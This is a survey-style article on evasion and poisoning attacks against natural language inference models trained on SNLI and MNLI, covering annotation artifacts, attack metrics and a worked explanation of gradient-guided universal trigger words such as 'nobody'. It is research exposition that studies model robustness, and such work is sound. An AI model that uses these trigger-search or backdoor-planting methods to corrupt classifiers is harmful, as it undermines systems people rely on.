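# Adversarial and poisoning attacks on natural language inference benchmarks (SNLI and MNLI)

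## The inference task, the two datasets and what an attacker can change

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A program reads both and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if it might be true. Two large English datasets dominate research on the task. A group at Stanford released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in 2015, and a group at New York University released a successor, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), in 2018.

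SNLI and MNLI became standard tests of language understanding, and then standard targets for researchers who wanted to know how much a high score on them meant. The two kinds of attack are evasion, which changes the input to a trained model to cause a wrong prediction, and poisoning, which changes the training data to alter how the trained model behaves. Changing a single character can be enough for evasion. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with BERT, a widely used language model. BERT assigned 92% confidence to the correct answer, that "In this network, Bin Ladin's agenda stood out" entails "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those people." When the attack replaced the final full stop with the letter g, BERT's answer changed to neutral.

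### What the labels mean

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to the people who wrote SNLI by means of one photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field," and three sentences to set against it:

- "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption leaves both open.
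- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs can't run and sit at the same time.

In logic, two sentences contradict each other only if no possible situation makes both true. The last example does not meet this definition, because dogs can run through a field while other pets sit on a couch. Logical entailment similarly requires that no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false.

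NLI has used a looser standard since the first shared competition on the task, in 2005. Its organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, wrote in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, using ordinary background knowledge. An inference only had to be very probable to count as true. For example, one text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers noted that he could have died of his wounds the following year, but they still labelled the pair true.

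Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) show in *Defining Textual Entailment* that the strict logical definition of entailment is both too broad and too narrow. A self-contradictory text logically implies every sentence, including ones on unrelated subjects. The definition also excludes inferences that any reader would draw. For example, readers infer from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Under their own definition, a text entails a sentence if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring it from the text.

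Under such a standard, new information can undo an inference, which never happens in classical logic. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of a group of people sitting around a rectangular table. A reader might infer that they are having a work meeting, but will drop that inference on learning that they are toddlers. An attacker who adds a harmless-looking clause to a premise may therefore change the correct label as well as the model's prediction.

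The first competition had only two labels, true and false. The three-way scheme came later, and SNLI helped to popularise it, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). The paper also criticises the framework for offering no normative basis for judging an inference correct. In practice, annotators decide the label by vote, but they have not voted on a pair that an attacker has edited. Many of the attacks in the following sections depend on the original label still being correct after the edit, a condition known as label preservation.

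### How the datasets came about

Before 2015 the hand-labelled collections were small, and those from the early competitions had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues collected 570,152 pairs by paying about 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to write them. The workers saw captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 descriptions of some 30,000 photos, but not the photos themselves. For each caption a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This method guaranteed equal numbers of the three labels, but it also left patterns in the wording that reveal the label, which the next section covers.

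"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same event. Otherwise, the pair is neutral. This ambiguity troubled earlier datasets. Bowman and colleagues addressed it by having both sentences describe one photo, so a reader can usually assume that the dog in the hypothesis is the dog in the premise. An attack that swaps one ocean for the other in a hypothesis depends on the same convention, because it produces a contradiction only if readers assume that both sentences describe the same event.

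For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers each chose a label without seeing the writer's. A label with at least three of the five votes became the "gold" label, which counts as correct. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, which scored 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, compared with 0.77 for contradiction. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Attacks often move a model from entailment to neutral, the label on which people disagree most. The second round of labeling covered every development and test pair, but more than nine in ten training pairs carry only the label their writer intended, so other workers would rarely have checked bad examples that a crowd worker planted there.

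Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) thought SNLI was too easy, as they explain in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its captions describe visible scenes, so sentences about time, belief or possibility are rare, and the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy. For MNLI they kept the procedure but took the premises from ten genres of American English. Under nearly the same instructions, annotators wrote three sentences about the situation or event in each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. Only five of the genres (fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine, telephone calls and travel guides) appear in the training data. Test pairs from these genres make up the "matched" set. The "mismatched" set comes from the other five: the 9/11 Commission report, face-to-face conversations,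 fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and a magazine about language.

| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Photo captions | Ten genres of writing and speech |
| Contributors | About 2,500 | 387 |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Development and test pairs | 10,000 each | 20,000 each |
| Mean premise length, in words and punctuation marks | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Validated pairs with all five votes the same | 58.3% | 58.2% |
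| Single votes that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Validated pairs with no majority | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Test accuracy of ESIM, a leading model in 2017 | 86.7% | 72.3% matched, 72.1% mismatched |

People agreed with one another as often on MNLI as on SNLI, but ESIM did much worse on MNLI. More surprisingly, it scored only 0.2 points lower on the mismatched set than on the matched set. Yet when Williams and colleagues ran the MNLI-trained ESIM on SNLI's test set, it scored 60.7%, 26 points below the same model design trained on SNLI. The mismatched premises come from genres that are new to the model, but the hypotheses come from the same pool of writers, who followed much the same instructions. That makes the mismatched set a fairly mild out-of-distribution test, meaning a test on data collected differently from the training data.

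### The models under attack

Three families of model appear often in the literature. The oldest are attention models built on fixed word vectors, such as ESIM. They represent each word by the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and learn from NLI pairs to compare words across the two sentences. Encoder models such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are first trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text, largely by predicting hidden words, and are then trained further ("fine-tuned") on NLI pairs to output a label. Large language models generate text, so a user can put the premise and hypothesis in a prompt and read the answer in the output.

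Models in the second family scored higher than those in the first. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) trained ESIM, from the first family, and BERT, from the second. Before any attack, ESIM scored 88.0% and BERT 90.7% on SNLI, and on matched MNLI they scored 76.9% and 83.9%. For the third family, *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses the development sets of both corpora.

### Why attackers chose this task

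Part of the reason is convenience. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, made MNLI one of the nine tasks in their General Language Understanding Evaluation, a test suite with a public leaderboard, and recommended SNLI as extra training data. A model built for GLUE therefore included an NLI classifier that researchers could attack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, packaged 16 published attacks as software that runs on all nine GLUE tasks, and noted that earlier literature had mainly dealt with text classification and entailment. Both datasets are free to download, but the MNLI test labels are private, so researchers often report results on the development set. Habit is the other reason. Chen and colleagues still treat SNLI and MNLI as the standard benchmarks in November 2026, and *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) still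 uses SNLI as the easy end of its range of tests.

The texts are also short, so an attack needs few queries to the model. Jin and colleagues list average lengths of 8 words for SNLI and 11 for MNLI, against 215 for IMDB film reviews. Their attack, TextFooler, tries out replacements word by word, and needed 1,134 queries to BERT for an average IMDB review. Chen and colleagues report 60 queries for an SNLI pair. But changing one word of an eight-word sentence is far more likely to change the meaning than changing one word of a long review.

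Logic can often determine the correct label of an NLI example after an edit, which it can't do for a film review. "Betty lives in Berlin" entails "Betty lives in Germany," and the entailment still holds if Munich replaces Berlin or Europe replaces Germany. *NatLogAttack* (2023) uses rules of this kind to generate attacks, and shows how older methods that lack them edited the same pair. TextFooler changed the hypothesis to "Betty dies in Germany," and BERT-Attack replaced Berlin with Prague in the premise. Both edits were supposed to preserve the entailment but destroyed it, so a model that stops answering "entailment" is correct. The same rules also allow the opposite attack, in which the edit deliberately changes the correct label and the attacker hopes the model will keep the old one.

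Attacks on NLI can be useful beyond security. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) describes them as a way to find out what a model has learned. The label depends on how two texts relate, and getting it right may take grammar, word meaning or knowledge of the world, so an edit can test one of these separately. Bowman and colleagues had noticed a weakness of this sort in 2015, before anyone attacked their corpus. All the models they tested failed on the premise "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" with the hypothesis "A soup bowl prepares a woman."

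### What an attacker can change, and what an attacker can see

An attacker's options depend on which text is within reach and how much the model reveals.

| | Option | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Text to change | Hypothesis | Rewrites the sentence under judgement and leaves the evidence alone |
| | Premise | Rewrites the evidence |
| | Training set | Adds or alters labelled pairs before training |
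| Information about the model | Gradients | Calculates from the model's internal numbers which change of word would raise its error most |
| | Probabilities | Submits edited pairs and watches the confidence in the right label fall |
| | Labels only | Submits edited pairs and learns only whether the label has changed |

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of access in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries; the attack is "score-based" if the replies contain probabilities and "decision-based" if they contain only labels. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

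Withholding the model's probabilities slows an attack but doesn't prevent it. Chen and colleagues compared eight attacks on BERT. The four that used probabilities needed between 13 and 86 queries per pair on average, depending on the method and the test set, while the four that used only labels took 1,000. With that larger budget, the label-only attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 1.3%, slightly below the 2.0% left by the best probability-based attack. An attacker may not need the target's outputs at all. In the transfer attacks NIST describes, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to find damaging edits and tries them on the real target. A substitute is easy to train for NLI because models for the task are trained on the same public data.

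Whatever access the attacker has to the model, an evasion attack has the four parts that Morris and colleagues distinguish. A goal function defines success, for instance as any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A transformation generates possible edits, such as synonyms or misspellings. Constraints exclude edits that change too much, and a search method selects which of the remaining edits to try next. The constraints have to keep the correct label the same, but they usually rely on a proxy, such as a minimum similarity between the old and new sentence or a limit on the number of changed words. Neither guarantees that the premise still bears the same relation to the hypothesis.

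By convention, most word-level attacks change only the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues let their system edit both sentences during training but only the hypothesis during evaluation, so that its results could be compared with earlier ones. Published results therefore provide much less evidence about the effects of tampering with the premise.

Poisoning requires access to the training data and can be done without querying the model. It can lower a model's accuracy in general or plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. Backdoors are the only attacks in NIST's taxonomy that require control of both training data and test inputs, because the attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later include it in a test input.

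### Two ways to score an attack

Post-attack accuracy is the share of attacked examples that the model still labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share that it labels incorrectly or, if the attacker wants a specific label, the share that it gives that label.

Suppose a model correctly labels ten entailment pairs before an attack. After the attack, it labels three of them "entailment", four "contradiction" and three "neutral", so post-attack accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 70% if the attacker wanted any wrong label, and 40% if the attacker wanted "contradiction".

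In a real test, the model makes some mistakes before any attack, so post-attack accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose the model had labelled only nine of the ten pairs correctly and the attack had flipped six of those. Post-attack accuracy over all ten pairs is still 30%, but the success rate over the nine pairs originally labelled correctly is 6/9, or 67%. Comparisons between papers are misleading if one counts the pairs the model had already mislabelled and the other excludes them.

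Post-attack accuracy can also fall far below the 33% or so expected from guessing, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment it fell to 2%. This can happen because the attacker tries one edit after another on the same pair and stops at the first that works. A score of 2% therefore means that for 98% of pairs, either the model was already wrong or the search found at least one damaging edit within its budget. The model may well have classified most of the edited pairs correctly.

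Both measures are reliable only if the original label is still correct after the edit. In the first example of ten pairs, a human reader might check the seven successes and find two like "Betty dies in Germany," where the correct answer has become "neutral." If those two are excluded and the original labels still hold for the other eight pairs, the model is right on three of eight. Post-attack accuracy rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the success rate drops from 70% to 62.5%, although the model's answers have not changed.

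## Labels that can be guessed without the premise

Many of the crowd workers who wrote sentences for SNLI and MNLI used the same few shortcuts. To write a false sentence, for example, a worker could say that the people in the photo were sleeping. These habits leave annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the wording that reveal the label without the reasoning the task is meant to test. A program that learns these patterns can correctly label about two thirds of SNLI's test pairs without reading the premises.

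### Hypothesis-only models

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained and tested a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, a setup known as a hypothesis-only model. They used fastText, a simple classifier that ignores word order except in pairs of neighbouring words. If the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, fastText could do no better than giving every pair the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time.

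Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same test in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their neural network, which reads the words in order, scored slightly higher.

| Accuracy without the premise | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
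| Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

A model with 75% accuracy on SNLI beats always guessing the most common label by about 40 points, but it beats a fastText classifier that sees only the hypothesis by only 8. Poliak and colleagues therefore recommended comparing every new NLI model with a version of itself that reads only hypotheses.

"Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference" tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets. The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, by the widest margin on SNLI. Some of its success on the other datasets came from knowledge of the world. In one dataset, the hypotheses say whether a participant in an event was sentient, and even without the premise, "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" false. In another, the builders had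 made many of the false hypotheses by swapping in a wrong word, as in "That is the way the system creations", so a model could do well by rejecting ungrammatical sentences.

### Words and lengths that give away the label

To find the words responsible in SNLI and MNLI, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

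PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. PMI is zero for a word unrelated to the label and positive for a word that occurs with the label more often than chance would predict. Equivalently, PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the label's share of the word's occurrences to the label's share of all the text.

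Suppose that "nobody" occurs 500 times in contradictions and never under the other labels, and that each label has a third of the text. Contradictions have 100% of the word's occurrences, three times their share of the text, so the PMI is log 3, or 1.10 in natural logarithms. If "zeppelin" occurs only five times, always in contradictions, its PMI is also 1.10. But this could be due to chance, because a large corpus has thousands of rare words and some will happen to occur under only one label.

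Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count. "Nobody" then has counts of 600, 100 and 100, so contradiction's share is 600/800, or 75%, and the PMI is log (0.75 ÷ 0.333) = 0.81. "Zeppelin" has counts of 105, 100 and 100, which give contradiction a share of 34.4% and a PMI of 0.03. As a result, "nobody" stays near the top of the list and "zeppelin" disappears from it.

The real lists suggest how the writers worked:

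| Label | Telltale words | Likely strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least, various | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, first, favorite, most, because | Add a plausible detail, cause or purpose |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, naked, cat | Negate the premise, or describe something incompatible with it |

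Three of the top ten contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list for SNLI refer to sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" is probably on the list because many of the photos show dogs.

Phrases can predict the label even better than single words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports that "nobody is" appears 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always in contradictions. "A human" signals entailment 93% of the time, because writers used it to replace "man" or "woman". But "tall human" is almost always neutral, because the caption doesn't mention height. Some phrases have no obvious logical connection with their label. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" are contradictions. MNLI's patterns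 are weaker. A hypothesis that starts with "Nobody" is a contradiction 99.7% of the time in SNLI and 77.1% of the time in MNLI.

Even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, so fastText's 67% accuracy comes from many small clues. The length of a hypothesis is also a clue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, because added details make a hypothesis longer, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some writers apparently produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of hypotheses with the other two labels.

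Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. In Bowman and colleagues' example of the two dogs, the entailment, "There are animals outdoors," contains two of the words that predict that label and omits the number of dogs, and the neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick." Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but they did not test this by giving other workers a different example.

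### Easy and Hard examples

A model that reads both sentences could learn the same clues. To see how much such models might rely on them, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. Examples that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise became the Easy set, and the rest became the Hard set. They then trained three attention models, ESIM, DAM and DIIN, on the full pairs.

| Accuracy | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MNLI matched, all | MNLI matched, Easy | MNLI matched, Hard |
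|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The Hard set makes up a third of SNLI's test pairs but accounts for about two thirds of DIIN's mistakes. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts" and that the field had overestimated their ability.

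The results don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. FastText scores zero on the Hard set by construction, so a model that had learned only fastText's clues would do very badly there. DIIN scored 72.7%, which it could hardly have done without using the premise. Its lower score on Hard pairs is consistent with reliance on artifacts, but those pairs may also be more difficult for other reasons.

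One possible reason is bad labels, since a mislabelled pair will often break the usual patterns and so end up among the hard ones. Liu and colleagues give an example from their set of hard pairs. The premise describes "a bare-chested man" fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring, and the hypothesis is about a gentleman "with no chest hair". The official label is entailment, but "bare-chested" means shirtless, not hairless, so a careful reader might well answer "neutral".

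Later encoder models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues found that BERT scored 80.3% on Gururangan and colleagues' Hard set for SNLI and 90.5% on the whole test set, while RoBERTa scored 82.7% and 91.7%. Liu and colleagues also built a stricter split, in which a pair counts as hard only if every telltale phrase in its hypothesis is associated with a wrong label, and as easy only if every one is associated with the right label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on these hard pairs and 98.9% on the easy ones.

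Gururangan and colleagues warn against solving the problem by discarding the Easy examples. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, creating a new artifact that points the other way. Models can also learn useful facts from the Easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. An artifact does not make an individual example wrong. "Nobody is in the pool" does contradict a premise about a boy in a pool. The problem is that the dataset as a whole has too few pairs in which a hypothesis containing "nobody" is true.

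Hard examples can also contain patterns that a hypothesis-only model cannot detect. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this first with an artificial version of SNLI. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. With code word A in the premise, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. With C in the premise, B meant contradiction. Neither code word predicts the label alone, so a model that reads only one sentence can do no better than chance. A model that reads both can get every answer right without understanding any of the original text.

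They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6% and solved 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. One of these pairs had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun "camera". A person can't tell the label from that noun, but children in front of cameras tend to smile, and the most similar training pairs were contradictions about smiling children. A low hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts.

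### Whether full models take the shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label true. Models that read both the premise and the hypothesis can still rely on a shortcut. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) built a small dataset in which the premise is a letter, a or b, and entails the hypothesis only if the hypothesis starts with the same letter. In the training set, they added a c to the end of every entailed hypothesis. A model trained on these pairs learned to predict the label from the c alone, so it failed on test pairs without it.

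In SNLI no clue is that reliable, and a model has to use the premise to raise its accuracy from 67% to 90%. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models still use the premise when the hypothesis strongly suggests one label. They chose 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label is now entailment.

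A model that ignored the premise would have given the same answer after the premise changed. A RoBERTa model trained on full pairs got about 73% of the new labels right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It was right on 90% of the pairs that changed from contradiction to entailment, but on only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that full models might be ignoring the premise, but doesn't prove it.

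In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) took MNLI pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random. For example, the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might now be paired with the premise "The dog barked." The right answer is then neutral, as it was for all 50 swapped MNLI pairs that they checked by hand. But the 12 fine-tuned models they tested changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. DeBERTa-large, which was right on 91% of ordinary MNLI pairs, kept its original answer after 31% of the swaps.

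The two results are compatible. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises gave decisive evidence about the hypothesis, while the random premises gave none. A model may use the premise when it is informative and rely on the wording of the hypothesis when it isn't. The datasets also differed, because Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI. SNLI assumes that the premise and hypothesis describe the same photo, so a random premise often contradicts the hypothesis, and "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked.

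How much a model relies on shortcuts depends on the data and the prompt. On RTE, an older and smaller entailment dataset with weaker artifacts, the fine-tuned models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. GPT-3, which was not fine-tuned on MNLI, changed its answers 93% of the time when the prompt contained only instructions. Adding three labelled examples of each class to the prompt lowered this to 62%, even though extra examples generally made GPT-3 more accurate on ordinary pairs.

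Román Jaimes made SNLI a harder test by requiring a model to label both an original example and an edited version correctly. He picked 468 examples whose hypotheses contain phrases that hint at the label, and had a language model edit each premise to change the label. A hypothesis-only model can never get both versions right, because the hypothesis is the same in both. ELECTRA-Small, a compact encoder model, labeled 81.6% of the individual originals and edited versions correctly, but got both versions of an example right only 63.5% of the time.

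Some of those failures may be disagreements about the correct label. The language models that checked the edits were instructed to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene and assume that anything it leaves out does not exist. Under that rule, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" would contradict the caption about the two dogs because the caption mentions no stick, but it is neutral under SNLI's own instructions.

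By 2026, work well beyond NLI also distinguished between a clue being in the data and a model using it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies AI judges that look for the mistake in another AI system's work. It moves one clue at a time and leaves the mistake where it was, so if the judge's answer changes, the clue must be the cause. Attackers can do much the same to an NLI classifier by adding a telltale word to a hypothesis, as the next section describes.

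### When language models write the hypotheses

Researchers now often replace crowd workers with language models, which is cheaper and faster. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions written for SNLI's workers and a third of SNLI's training premises. Each model wrote 133,629 training hypotheses. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% of SNLI's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

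They then trained a hypothesis-only BERT on each set and tested it on all four:

| Source of training hypotheses | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Labels were even easier to guess when language models wrote the hypotheses. GPT-4 had the most accurate labels of the three models but also the most predictable hypotheses. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of the total. In a fuller version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that a classifier given only the ten most informative words could correctly label more than 60% of each model's hypotheses. On SNLI, the same method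 was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

The models also seem to share biases. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did better on those of the other two models than on SNLI, though for GPT-4 the advantage was small. The models share some biases with people too, since the classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI itself. Part of the overlap may come from the instructions, which were the same for the models and the people. For example, Mistral's contradictions overused "sitting" and "couch", which both occur in the two-dogs example. Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt, so they could not tell how much a different one would have helped. They also did not measure whether models trained on such data are less robust.

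A hypothesis-only test can also miss artifacts in synthetic data. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) describes a manual check of 100 generated NLI examples, in which some entailed hypotheses repeated the premise almost word for word and contradictions often just swapped one word for its opposite. Detecting either pattern requires both the premise and the hypothesis, but a model can exploit them with very little understanding.

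A low score can also mislead if the model was not trained on the dataset's hypotheses. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, includes a test in which two 27-billion-parameter language models received only the hypothesis. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell from 77–88 to 21–29, and the paper takes this as a sign that the data are free of simple artifacts. That inference holds only if the models were first trained on the hypotheses. A model that is only prompted has not learned how the writers worded the hypotheses for each label, and if it answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing, it will score low however many artifacts the data contain.

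## One added word that changes the answer for almost any pair

Some words predict a label so strongly that they can override the rest of the pair. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added only the word "nobody" to the start of SNLI hypotheses, and ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.49% to 0.03%.

A universal adversarial trigger is a word that changes a model's answer for almost any pair when added to the hypothesis. It is called universal because the attacker uses the same word for every pair, whereas most evasion attacks require a separate edit for each one. The attacker needs full access to a model, including its gradients, to find the word, but only needs to be able to submit a hypothesis to use it.

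### How the search finds the word

The attacker picks a wrong label to aim for, say contradiction, and collects pairs with a different correct label, say entailment. The aim is to find the word w that makes this quantity as small as possible:

average over all pairs of L(contradiction, f(premise, w + hypothesis))

Here f is the model and L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target label. The loss is close to 0 when the probability of "contradiction" is close to 1, and large when that probability is low. Averaging over the whole set favours a word that works on most pairs over one that works very well on a few.

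Trying every word on every pair would be slow. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 3,000 pairs, it would take 60 million runs of the model. Wallace and colleagues avoid most of these runs by adapting HotFlip, an earlier attack that estimates the effect of a swap from the gradient. The model represents each word as a vector, and the gradient g shows how the loss would change if the added word's vector moved slightly in any direction. Replacing the current word, with vector e, by a word with vector e′ changes the loss by roughly

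(e′ − e) · g

where g is the average gradient over a batch of pairs. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as if it had the same slope everywhere. Since e · g is the same for every candidate, the search can rank the whole vocabulary by computing one dot product per word, e′ · g. The most negative score is the most promising.

Suppose that word vectors have only two dimensions, the batch has two pairs and the current word is "the":

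| Word | Vector | Score on pair 1, gradient (−3, 0) | Score on pair 2, gradient (−1, 2) | Score with average gradient (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| nobody | (2, 0) | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| cat | (1, −1) | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| outdoors | (−1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Cat" is the best word for pair 2, but "nobody" has the lowest average. Replacing "the" with "nobody" should change the average loss by −4 − 1 = −5.

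If the loss with "the" is 3, it can't fall by 5, because cross-entropy is never negative. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large one. The search therefore uses the scores only to shortlist words (40 in the SNLI experiment). It then runs the model with each shortlisted word and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. If "nobody" gives a loss of 0.1 and "cat" 0.7, it keeps "nobody", which raises the probability of "contradiction" from about 5% (a loss of 3) to about 90%. The search then takes a new batch, computes a new gradient with "nobody" in place and repeats until the word stops changing.

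### What one word did to the models

Wallace and colleagues ran the search on ESIM and DAM together, averaging their gradients. They left a third model out of the search, a version of DAM that uses ELMo, which gives each word a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. The table shows accuracy on the SNLI test set for some of the most damaging words.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DAM | DAM with ELMo (held back) |
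|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (no change) | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | (no change) | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| | sleeping | 6.06% | 15.84% | 28.86% |
| Contradiction | (no change) | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |
| | inspiring | 78.00% | 65.83% | 70.56% |

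DAM classified 99.43% of the entailment pairs and 91.54% of the neutral pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front. Predictions on contradiction pairs were much harder to change. Across the five best words, accuracy on these pairs fell by an average of 8 points for ESIM, 18 for DAM and 19 for the model not used in the search.

This is a fairly easy test of whether triggers transfer, because all three models learned from the same data and two have nearly the same design. In a harder test, Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found triggers on ESIM and used them against the encoder model ELECTRA-Small. Its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 25.8% on entailment pairs and from 86.7% to 25.8% on neutral pairs, but only from 91.1% to 83.6% on contradictions.

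An attacker hardly needs the gradient to find a damaging word for entailment pairs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) sampled random words and kept the most damaging one, "sisters", which cut an SNLI classifier's accuracy on these pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%. Even a hand-picked word, "spaghetti", cut it to 19.6%. But selecting the most damaging word matters. When Verma and Agarwal added random words without selecting among them, ELECTRA-Small still labelled 71.2% of entailment pairs correctly.

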